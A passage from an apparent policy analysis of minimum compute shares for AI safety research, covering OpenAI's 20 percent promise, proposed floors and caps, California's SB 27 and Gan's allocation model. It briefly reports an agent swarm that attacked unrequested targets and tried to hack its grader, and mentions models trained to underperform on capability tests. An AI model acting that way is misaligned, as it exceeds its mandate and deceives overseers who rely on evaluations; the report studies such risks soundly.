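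With matching units and a 1 percent risk, the first dollars would have to be about 2.4 times as effective as Jones assumes for any spending to be worthwhile. His broader conclusion still holds if the risk is about 5 percent, roughly the typical researcher's estimate in a large survey he cites, or if future people count. It doesn't follow in the case he presents as cautious, which assumes a 1 percent risk and counts only people alive today.

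A simpler test doesn't need the curve. The United States has about 340 million people, so at $10 million a life, an extra $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by at least 1 in 340,000. If the risk is 1 percent, the money has to remove only about 1/3,400 of that risk.

Jones's curve implies that the first $10 billion would lower the risk by about 1 in 900,000, which is too little to justify the spending. But that curve is a guess about the effect of spending trillions. In a field with perhaps a few hundred specialists, the first billions could easily lower the risk more than the curve implies, provided there are enough good people and projects to fund. In his slides, Jones calls $100 billion a year straightforward to justify. To be worth spending, each year's $100 billion would need to lower the risk by about 1 in 34,000, which is possible, but nobody has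 evidence that it would.

### Doubts about the risk and the value of life

Economists who discussed the paper questioned its other inputs. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, notes that survey answers about extinction can depend on the framing of the questions. Lashkari also asks whether anyone can separate safety spending from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals to reduce the risk would affect both. For comparison, Lashkari puts US spending on limiting climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP.

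*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) looks at what governments pay to prevent a rare disaster. The United States has spent up to about $3 billion on defence against asteroids since 2015. By Chevalier's rough estimate, this lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by about 12 in a million. That is about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Chevalier takes as Jones's benchmark. At that rate, removing a 1 percent risk would be worth $7,500 per person instead of $100,000.

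Low spending on asteroid defence doesn't prove that low spending is right. Voters may struggle to judge very small risks. In a 2023 survey, 60 percent of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority. Chevalier's other explanation is that countries behave much as companies do. A country that prevents a global disaster pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so other countries can leave the job to it. A spending floor in one country would face the same problem.

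Some people would value preventing extinction far more than Jones does, because it would also allow future generations to exist. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think governments can't rely on that argument, since it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks. That is plausible for AI, but as the recalculation shows, the case for spending more depends heavily on how large the risk is and what the money achieves.

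### Is safety underfunded a thousandfold?

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about Jones's paper, claims that spending is too low by a factor of more than 1,000. The post compares 1 to 8 percent of US GDP with global safety spending of just over $100 million in 2024, and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times that amount.

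The $100 million figure is too low for today and probably misses much of what the companies themselves spend. Anthropic's safety research compute alone may now cost close to $1 billion a year. Jones's minimum of $310 billion is about 300 times that, and including other developers' spending would narrow the gap further.

The 1 to 8 percent target is also unreliable because it comes from the model with mismatched units. If the risk is 5 percent, the recommended spending in the corrected model is still about $2.6 trillion a year, over a thousand times current spending even if the whole industry already spends $2 billion. If the risk is 1 percent and Jones is right about effectiveness, there is no gap.

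The figures being compared also measure different things. Jones counts slowing AI down as mitigation, and the 4 percent of GDP in his Covid comparison was lost economic activity rather than a research budget. Alignment research couldn't absorb $310 billion a year anyway, since that would pay for 155,000 researchers at $2 million each.

A spending floor couldn't raise such a sum either. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and even a third of that is under $17 billion. Safety research may well deserve several times its current funding, but the thousandfold figure is far less certain than the post makes it sound.

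### Would the money save more lives elsewhere?

A commenter on the same post, Midtermist12, raises the different objection that charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to help people, save a life in poor countries for about $5,000. That is 1/2,000 of the $10 million in Jones's calculation.

The $10 million is the most that the US government would pay to save a life, whereas the $5,000 is what it costs the charities to save one. Comparing AI safety work with the charities therefore requires an estimate of its own cost per life saved. To match them, $10 billion of AI safety work would have to save 2 million lives on average. With about 8 billion people in the world, that means lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.025 percentage points, which is a fortieth of a 1 percent risk.

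That is a much harder test than the one based on $10 million per American life. On Jones's curve, the first $10 billion would save about 9,000 lives worldwide on average, at more than $1 million each, so the charities would save far more lives for the same money. A donor who thinks the risk is small, or doubts that research can reduce it, has good reason to give to global health instead.

The charities couldn't keep saving lives for $5,000 each if they received as much as Jones proposes for AI. At that price, $310 billion would save 62 million people a year, about as many as die worldwide from all causes. Impatient_Longtermist also replies that Jones is addressing policymakers, who already use the $10 million figure for other safety rules.

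The objection matters least for a spending floor, because a developer that has to move compute into safety would otherwise use it to serve customers or build a more powerful model. A donor, by contrast, could fund malaria nets instead of alignment research.

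## What minimum shares for safety have been promised or proposed?

The minimum shares promised or proposed for safety range from 5 percent to a third. OpenAI promised a share of its own resources, while researchers and campaigners have asked others to spend more. The figures are hard to compare because some are shares of money and others of compute, and some cover only research while others cover everything a company's chips do.

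### A third of research budgets

In October 2023, a week before Britain hosted an international AI safety summit, a group of scientists published a paper asking companies and governments to devote at least one third of their AI research and development funding to safety and ethical use. The group included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. According to Insurance Journal, it had three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and a Nobel laureate. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, asked developers for the same share that month. Bengio and colleagues kept the figure in a revised version of their paper, published in *Science* in May 2024.

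The request is for a share of money, with no deadline. It is also fairly broad, since "ethical use" could include work on bias or privacy that has little to do with alignment or catastrophic misuse.

The scientists didn't calculate the one-third figure. They described it as comparable to what funders spend on capability, which is roughly an argument for equal spending. But if the rest of a research budget goes to capability, capability still gets twice as much as safety.

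Even Anthropic, which reports using 6 percent of its research compute for safety research, would have to increase that share more than fivefold to reach a third. If its classifiers and half of its mixed projects also counted, its share would be about 16 percent, on the earlier assumptions about their size, and would still need to double.

Some companies objected to such regulation because of compliance costs and the risk of disproportionate liability. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist, called the complaint that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous" and said sandwich shops face more rules than AI companies do. That may be a fair answer to companies that want no rules, but it isn't a reason to set the safety spending share at a third rather than a tenth or a half. The scientists also wanted governments to make developers liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented.

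### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this work over those four years.

People often shorten this to 20 percent of OpenAI's compute, which is a much larger promise. The original wording tied the amount to the company's capacity in July 2023, so the share would shrink as the company bought more chips. The wording also left open whether the team would get 20 percent of that capacity every year, or 20 percent of one year's worth spread over four.

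Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year when it made the promise, and its compute then tripled every year, as its compute spending was due to between 2025 and 2026. The team's share of the total would be as follows.

| Year | OpenAI's total compute | Share if the team gets 20 units a year | Share if it gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
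| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

OpenAI could therefore have met the literal terms of its promise while devoting less than 1 percent of its compute to this work by the fourth year. The share would be higher if growth were slower than threefold, or if "secured" included chips on order.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, when its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* quotes a post in which Leike wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing several anonymous people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Their account is consistent with Leike's post.

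OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied at first that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. That August, Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. Unlike the earlier promise, this one has no 2023 cut-off, which makes it bigger, but it covers "safety efforts" rather than one team's research. Those efforts could include classifiers, testing before a release and perhaps some of the training that makes a model follow instructions. Twenty percent of the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026 would be $10 billion, perhaps ten times the cost of Anthropic's safety research compute. OpenAI has published no accounts that would show whether it spends close to that much.

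The episode is the best available evidence on voluntary minimums, and it is discouraging. But it is only one case, and the promise was unusually easy to break. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how much compute the company had secured in July 2023, so outsiders could not calculate the team's promised share.

Haykel, writing for ARI, concludes from OpenAI's record that developers need a financial reason to do this research. Haykel proposes a 25 percent tax credit for frontier developers that spend more on safety and security research than they did the year before, publish their findings and maintain a safety framework. The 25 percent is the share of the cost taxpayers would cover, and no company would have to spend anything.

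The worked example suggests that the incentive is weaker than the headline rate implies. A fictional company spends $40 million on qualifying research, and a quarter of that, $10 million, becomes exempt from tax. At the US federal corporate rate of 21 percent, the exemption saves the company $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of what it spent, whereas a true tax credit would save it the full $10 million. A 5 percent saving seems very unlikely to change the behavior of a developer that was refusing chips to its own safety team.

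### Minimums for customers and for safety

In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development. A week later, in August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests two minimums. A developer would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers, and either use at least 25 percent for "transparent" safety research or give that share to safety nonprofits. At most 5 percent would remain for making models more powerful.

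This 25 percent applies to all of the company's compute, so it requires more than it first appears to. In Dean and Larsen's example firm, which has 100 units of compute, it comes to 25 units, while a third of research compute is about 23. The 70 and 25 percent minimums together leave only 5 units for everything else, and the firm has 7 idle units, so it couldn't comply even if it abandoned capability research. A regulator would have to exclude idle chips from the base or lower one of the minimums.

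The AI Futures Project offers both numbers as examples and doesn't derive them. The group says it spent most of a week on the proposals and expects to revise them. It would start the safety minimum at around 5 percent and raise it towards 25 percent once the arrangement produced real safety progress. The starting share is low enough that companies would do little harm if they misused all of it for capability research. The group wants an immediate trial at 5 to 20 percent.

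The full restrictions would begin at about the point where a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Group members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start slowing development aggressively before then.

A 5 percent minimum would require Anthropic to devote only slightly more of its compute to safety. The 6 percent of research compute it devotes to safety is about 4 percent of its total compute, if research uses the 73 percent that doesn't serve paying customers. The transparency requirement would be harder to meet, because the company would have to publish the results and code of everything it ran on the safety compute, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Research that a company keeps to itself wouldn't count toward the minimum, even if it was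 useful.

The publication requirement is meant to spare the regulator from deciding which research is really about safety. The group reasons that a company wouldn't use this compute for capability research, because it would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. This is clever but probably too optimistic. Under a minimum, the company has to spend the compute on published work of some kind, so capability research costs it nothing extra. It might well choose a project that improves its own product, even if its rivals improve too. Publication takes away the lead such a project would give, which matters a lot in a race, and makes flagrant cheating easy to spot, but it doesn't make safety research the more attractive choice.

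The group allows for some of this. In its forecasts, it assumes that the 25 percent spent on safety advances capability as much as another 5 percent spent on capability research would. It also recognises that too much openness could undermine the safety work, because a company that must publish everything may keep its best models and newest methods out of its safety experiments. Researchers would then be studying systems that differ from the ones people should worry about. They could therefore ask outside auditors to approve further redactions, and the auditors would make sure that any capability progress was still made public.

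The minimum for customers needs its own protection, because serving customers can also feed into research. A developer could have a friendly outside firm use its model to generate training data, count that use as serving a customer, and buy the data back. The group proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on their customers' conversations.

### Amodei's extra year or two

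In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers should slow down so that safety research can catch up. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have learned little from models that couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Current models can do both, so they are worth studying. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment.

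Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

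Extra time and a larger share of compute can produce the same amount of safety research. Suppose critical models are two years away and a developer gives safety 6 units of compute a year, or 12 in all. Delaying those models by a year would raise the total to 18, as would keeping the date and giving safety 9 units a year. Extra time has some advantages, since researchers often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next, and good researchers take years to train. But the benefit of a delay depends on how much of the extra year's research the company devotes to safety. If safety gets 6 percent of research compute, most of that research would still go to other work.

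Under the three-step plan, developers would first give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would later seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, in Karpf's judgement, was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown that holds every company to the same pace would tend to keep the leader ahead. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but this conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to set the limits.

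In November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from that month to January, partly to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch. The delay doesn't in itself move compute to safety, because the chips set aside for the run can serve customers or test new training methods in the meantime. Amodei's essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier in general. Amodei still considers an outright pause neither feasible nor desirable.

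### 25 percent by 205 points

The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes a minimum tied to model capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Companies would promise, ideally under government pressure, to devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the index, and a larger share after that.

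The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power. According to ptd, safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital cost, and 25 is the middle of that range.

The comparison with nuclear power shows that a dangerous industry can spend this much on safety and still operate, but it is a weak basis for choosing a share for AI research. A nuclear plant's safety budget goes to things engineers already know how to build and can test, such as containment buildings and emergency cooling. The nearest equivalents in AI are guardrails and external security. Alignment research is closer to working out how a reactor behaves in the first place, and the cost of a containment building is little guide to what that should cost. Nuclear regulators set standards for a plant rather than requiring it to spend a quarter of its budget on safety, and the share is whatever it costs to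 meet those standards. If anything, the nuclear example favours standards over a spending floor.

The 205 comes from a separate calculation about damage. ptd puts the cost of the worst nuclear disaster, Chernobyl, at $700 billion, and the cost of arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169. ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, because a 5-point rise used to correspond to a doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete.

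At $6 billion, damage would have to grow about 117-fold to match Chernobyl:

log₂(700/6) ≈ 6.9 doublings, and 169 + (6.9 × 5) ≈ 203

At $3 billion it would have to grow about 233-fold:

log₂(700/3) ≈ 7.9 doublings, and 169 + (7.9 × 5) ≈ 208

A target of 205 is well within that range, but the range depends almost entirely on the assumption that danger doubles every 5 points. If it doubled every 10 points instead, the range would be about 238 to 248. The record of attacks doesn't favour either rate, and the damage from a hack depends at least as much on the victim's defences as on the model. The post itself calls the assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate.

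Epoch AI scored the leading model at 174 in November 2026, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate:

(205 − 174) / 14 ≈ 2.2 years

That puts 205 in early 2029, or around the end of 2027 if progress were twice as fast. The faster date deserves some weight because the November score was above the earlier trend. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) go further, all giving median estimates of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher.

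This uncertainty is the best argument for a trigger based on capability. A law requiring 25 percent by 2029 could take effect far too late, whereas a trigger based on a score would take effect sooner if progress sped up. But a company can avoid the trigger by keeping its strongest model private or training it to do badly on the relevant tests. A trigger at 205 would also come late. The post cites an estimate that AI will outperform top human experts at nearly everything at a score of 210, which at 14 points a year is about four months after 205. A developer that waited for the trigger could move its chips to safety work in that time, but it would struggle to find enough researchers and worthwhile experiments to use them. A gradual increase from today's level would be much more useful than a jump at 205.

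ptd admits that 25 percent at that stage is obviously not enough, and defends it as something that could actually happen and would set a precedent. This is a reasonable political argument. It means, though, that the number reflects what companies might accept more than what safety requires.

### Caps on capability research

Unlike a spending floor, a cap limits what a developer may spend on making models more powerful. Dean and Larsen propose a cap based on compute accounts that an independent auditor would check. They show how a 20 percent cap might affect their example firm. The table compares this with the AI Futures Project's two minimums, assuming that under those minimums no chips are idle and classifiers count as part of serving customers.

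| Use of 100 units | Now | With a 20 percent cap | With minimums of 70 and 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and safeguard classifiers | 25 | 63 | 70 |
| Safety and other research that does little for capability | 4 | 11 | 25 |
| Capability research | 64 | 19 | 5 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 | 0 |

(The capped firm's capability total is 20, because it reuses one unit of customer conversations for training.)

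The cap frees 45 units of research compute, and Dean and Larsen illustrate how a firm might then give safety research 7 extra units. But the cap doesn't require this, and a company could give all 45 to paying customers and still comply. A 10 percent floor with no cap would require more safety compute but wouldn't limit capability research, because the example firm could take the 6 units it needs from customers and keep all 64 for capability research. Gan tries to determine where the extra safety compute should come from.

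A strict cap could reduce safety research. Westover and Sheffield would leave narrowly defined safety work out of the capped total, but they suggest dropping that exemption if it proves too hard to judge. Safety experiments would then compete with capability experiments for the same 20 units. A company under commercial pressure would probably cut the safety experiments first, so a cap without the exemption would also need a minimum for safety research.

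Percentage caps also restrict companies less as they grow. The example firm now uses 66 units on capability, counting reused conversations. If its total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a 20 percent cap would allow 66 units again after about ten months, and a 15 percent cap after about thirteen. Dean and Larsen estimate from their own modelling that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to prepare something more durable.

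California lawmakers may be the first to try combining a cap on frontier research with a minimum for safety. Senate Bill 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research from April 2027, though the percentage is still blank. From July, the governor's Office of Emergency Services could also choose to set a minimum share for safety. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

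The bill covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of its sponsors, strongly support it but worry that the cap ignores research done with models below that threshold. Better training methods keep making small models stronger, so a developer could move much of its research to them. If officials set a safety minimum as a share of the research the cap counts, that move would lower the minimum too.

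Mowshowitz (2026) also endorses the bill in *RTFB*, but would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind welcomed the bill. One OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, had mixed feelings because it might lead the state to regulate by fractions of compute.

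## If safety research gets more computing power, who should give it up?

Few of a developer's chips sit idle, so a required minimum of computing power for safety research must take chips from other uses. Taking them from customers reduces service now, while taking them from capability research delays better models. That delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also exposes people to the dangers of each level along the way for longer.

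Gan compares the two sources in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The model follows one developer through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. A regulator wants to minimize the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, but will accept only a limited loss of service to customers and a delay of at most 12 months in reaching any level of capability.

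### The model in four equations

The developer divides its compute between capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*):

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

At full speed, capability research gets 50 percent, safety 5 percent and customers 45 percent.

Capability, *F*, rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. Its pace is:

pace = φ(*F*) × √(*x* × *K*)

*K* is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months. φ is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold over the period because better models help to build the next ones. Because of the square root, halving research's share of compute slows progress by only 29 percent at any moment. The takeoff then lasts 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay would be longer if the developer's compute did not keep growing during the takeoff.

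Safety knowledge, *S*, grows each month by:

σ × [½ + ½√(*s*/5%)]

The first half is learning that needs no compute of its own, such as what staff notice about models already in use. The second half depends on safety's share. With a share of 5 percent, the bracket equals 1. Doubling the share to 10 percent gives:

½ + ½√2 ≈ 1.21

So twice the compute produces only about a fifth more learning.

The last equation gives the hazard, which is the monthly danger of a catastrophe if none has happened yet:

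hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*)

*h* is the risk from running models at a given capability level, and it builds up for as long as the developer stays at that level. *k* is the risk from training a more capable model, and it is the same for each step up, however long the step takes. Safety knowledge reduces both. Gan sets σ at 0.086, so a month of safety work at the 5 percent share lowers all later risk by about 8 percent, and a year lowers it by 64 percent.

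*H* is the hazard added up over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed, *H* is about 1.39, so the chance is 75 percent.

### What customers' compute would buy

In the first case, customers give up all the extra compute and capability research keeps its 50 percent. Gan's earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), calls this a safety floor. Customers lose some service, but no model is delayed.

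In the main example, customers may lose 11.5 percent of the value of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. Gan assumes that this value rises with the square root of compute. Customers can therefore go from 45 percent of compute to 35.2 percent:

√(35.2/45) ≈ 0.885

Cutting compute by more than a fifth reduces the value of service by 11.5 percent. The freed chips raise safety's share of compute from 5 to 14.77 percent. Gan chose the 11.5 percent loss as a setting, so 14.77 percent is the share safety can reach at that loss, not a recommended minimum.

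| Safety's share of compute | Risk, if 75% at full speed | Risk, if 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.77 percent throughout | 58% | 16% |
| Over a third at first, falling to 5 percent | 51% | 14% |

Customers lose the same amount of service in the last two rows. Giving safety research more compute early works better because knowledge gained in the first months reduces the danger in every later month. Three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability scale, which the developer crosses in the last three months. Diverting a given share of compute early also takes less service from customers, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models then.

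A simpler schedule does nearly as well. If safety gets about 26 percent of compute for roughly the first year and 5 percent after that, the risk falls from 75 to 52 percent. A legislature could write this schedule into law, although the developer would have to find good uses for five times as much safety compute almost immediately.

The case for spending early depends on a questionable assumption in Gan's baseline, that a month of safety research yields no more knowledge at the end of the period than at the start, even though AI makes capability research ten times as productive by then. The AI Futures Project expects time late in the process to be much more valuable, because smarter AI systems could help with alignment, and would rather slow development then. Gan calculates that safety's share could rise relative to customers' only if safety research became more than about three times as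 productive over the period. If AI helped safety research as much as it helps capability research in the model, the increase would be tenfold.

### When capability research should pay

Moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or about three days. The delay lets more safety knowledge build up before the dangerous stages, so in the main example, taking the point from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than taking it from customers.

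How much customers lose from a delay to capability research depends on what happens to the chips when that research is finished. If all the chips can switch to serving customers, customers' share rises from 45 to 95 percent, and each day of delay postpones that increase. If none can switch, customers' share stays at 45 percent, and they lose only by waiting longer for better models. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic warns that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, which gives some support to the second possibility.

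The table shows the effect of giving safety one more percentage point of compute when it already has 14.77 percent. It measures lost service against what customers would have received during the full-speed takeoff period.

| Source of the compute | Cut in *H* | Service lost | Cut in *H* per 1% of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.3% | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if all its chips can later serve customers | 0.041 | 2.1% | 0.019 |
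| Capability research, if none can | 0.041 | 1.2% | 0.035 |

Taking compute from customers loses less value in the first of the two cases for research, and taking it from capability research loses less in the second. The two options are equal when customers would get 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff period. If customers would get more than that, delay loses a lot of value and they should give up the chips, but if they would get less, capability research should give up some too.

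When the budget for lost service is small, choosing where the computing power comes from matters less than spending early. Even if none of the research chips can later serve customers, allowing cuts to research lowers the risk only from 57.7 to 54.8 percent when shares stay constant, and from 51.0 to 50.1 percent when spending comes early.

Where the compute comes from matters more when the safety floor is high. Each further point taken from customers hurts them more, because they have less left. Once safety's share passes about 28 percent of all compute, taking more from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could later use every chip the research frees. In Gan's baseline, the AI Futures Project's 25 percent could still come from customers, but a floor of a third of all compute should come partly from capability research.

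### What Anthropic's accounts suggest

The 63.5 percent break-even point assumes that capability research starts with half the compute. When capability research has a larger share, losing one percentage point slows it less, so less is lost by taking compute from it. Gan finds that if capability research has more than 64 percent of compute, it should give up chips whatever customers could do with them later. Below 42 percent, customers should give up compute instead, even if they couldn't use any of the freed chips.

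Anthropic appears to be above the upper limit, because at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. The figure for 2025 was at least 62 percent, just under the limit, so the answer for this company may have changed within a year. Gan also cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on research in 2025, which is close to the model's baseline.

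But not all of that 73 percent is capability research. If it is split as in Dean and Larsen's example firm, capability research gets about 59 percent of the total, which is below the limit. The answer would then depend again on how many of the freed chips customers could use. Since 73 percent is a minimum, the true share could be higher.

Gan has a better argument that doesn't need an exact share. Anthropic says demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, and calls itself "first and foremost a research lab". It seems to sell less service than customers would buy so that it can keep chips for research. Among other things, that research gives Anthropic a lead over its rivals, which is worth much more to the company than to the public. A regulator who cares about catastrophes would therefore trim research before rationing customers further.

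The answer is even more sensitive to how quickly extra service loses its value. Gan assumes that four times the compute is worth twice as much to customers. If it were worth only 1.4 times as much, the chips should come from capability research in both of the cases in the table, and if it were worth 2.8 times as much, they should come from customer service in both. Estimates of how buyers respond to the price of AI models' output suggest that extra service loses value quickly, which also favours taking compute from capability research. However, those estimates cover only short-run responses, and customers may find more uses for cheap AI over time.

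The evidence favours taking at least part of the compute from Anthropic's capability research, but not by a wide margin. There is much less evidence about other developers.

### The judgements behind the numbers

The model takes the 75 percent risk and the 18 months from figures that the AI Futures Project gave "for the sake of example", so it isn't independent evidence that the risk is 75 percent. Gan treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range. The 25 percent alternative is a forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk is 5 percent, early safety spending lowers it to 2.6 percent. The break-even point is the same in all these cases, because a lower starting risk shrinks the benefit of both sources equally.

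The assumed productivity of safety research matters more. The AI Futures Project guessed that a system of outside risk assessors and limits on risk could reduce the risk from 75 percent to about 40. Gan assumes instead that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect, and uses this to calculate how much a month of safety research must achieve. If the pause reduced the risk only to 50 percent, early spending would leave it at 58 percent instead of 51.

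A larger error would undo most of the benefit. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes and the underlying dangers are unchanged, the full-speed risk is 98 percent, and raising safety's share to 14.5 percent lowers it only to 97 percent. Customers would give up just as much under a floor.

In the worst case, slowing research increases the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would spend three months at a capability level with a hazard of 2 percent a month, for a total of 6 percent. Slowing down stretches this to four months. If nobody learns anything useful from the delay, the total rises to 8 percent. If researchers use the time to cut the hazard to 1.4 percent a month, the total falls to 5.6 percent.

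Gan proves more generally that if safety work produces no knowledge, moving compute from capability research to safety raises the risk, because the developer spends longer at each dangerous level and gains nothing from the extra time. In the calibrated model, the extra time does more harm than good if safety research is less than about 16 percent as productive as Gan assumes. Taking compute from capability research can still lower the risk at that point, because the added compute directly helps safety, but taking it from customers lowers the risk more.

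Unlike a permanent cut in research's share of computing power, a complete pause lets chips accumulate, so the developer passes through the dangerous levels faster afterwards. An early pause can therefore lower the risk even if nobody learns anything from it, but only if progress is very rapid once the pause ends.

A legislature would have to choose a share before anyone knew which of these assumptions was right. Gan tests fixed shares under 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten where safety research doesn't also make models more powerful, a share chosen in advance leaves the risk within 0.3 percentage points of what the best share, chosen with full knowledge, would achieve. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the limit on lost service largely determines how much compute the regulator can assign to safety. Knowing more therefore wouldn't change the choice much,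 even where the research barely works.

When safety research speeds up capability, the gap grows to as much as 5.9 points with the 11.5 percent limit. Better models then arrive sooner and make up for some of the lost service. A regulator who knew this would have required more safety compute. Capability spillover is therefore worth measuring both before setting a floor and when checking whether a company has met it.

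### What happens when there are rivals

The main model has only one developer and represents a competitor through the 12-month limit on delay. The limit is based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted development, and it doesn't change in response to what the developer does. The developer has no interests of its own and follows the regulator's allocation.

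Real developers are unlikely to be so compliant. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company won't slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't build AI that improves itself. Taking compute from its capability research would threaten the part of the business it considers most important.

In the companion paper on competing developers, Gan looks at three companies that each choose how much compute to put into capability research. Safety stays at 5 percent of compute, so any fall in risk comes from slower development.

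| Who slows down | Capability research's share | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% at all three | 75% |
| One developer | 0.06% at that developer, 35% at the others | 57% |
| All three, by at most 12 months | 7.7% at all three | 47% |
| All three, by as much as is best for them jointly | 0.06% at all three | 6% |

When one developer almost stops its research, its rivals slow down somewhat, but the risk falls only about a quarter as much as it would if all three developers did the same. This is a strong reason to apply any cut in research to every leading developer at once.

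The 6 percent risk in the last row is hard to take literally because it assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months through a 69-month takeoff. Developers would end up with about 2,900 times as many chips as they started with, bought while they were doing almost no capability research. The 12-month version is more realistic, and its 47 percent risk is close to the 51 percent that early safety spending achieves in the main model without any delay.

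Competition also weakens a minimum safety share when the computing power for it comes from serving customers. If safety's share rises to 25 percent and capability research stays at 50 percent, Gan's equations give a risk of about 46 percent. If developers respond by racing harder, the risk is the 53.6 percent described earlier, and about a quarter of the benefit is lost. If the same 25 percent came with a rule that set the best joint pace for all developers, the risk would be 4.1 percent, though that figure depends on the same implausible growth in compute.

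Most proposed floors don't specify which use of compute should shrink. A developer in a race would probably protect its research and take the chips from customers, as long as it could afford the lost revenue. Anthropic already seems to put research ahead of customers who want to buy more. At a company in that position, a floor would need to be paired with a cap on capability research for the compute to come from that research, the preferred source in Gan's model.

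## What do laws and official agreements require today?

None of the main laws on frontier AI sets an amount that developers must spend on safety or security. The nearest thing is a European code of practice, which calls for suitable staff, money and compute but gives no figures. Most of the other rules require companies to publish how they handle severe risks and then follow what they published.

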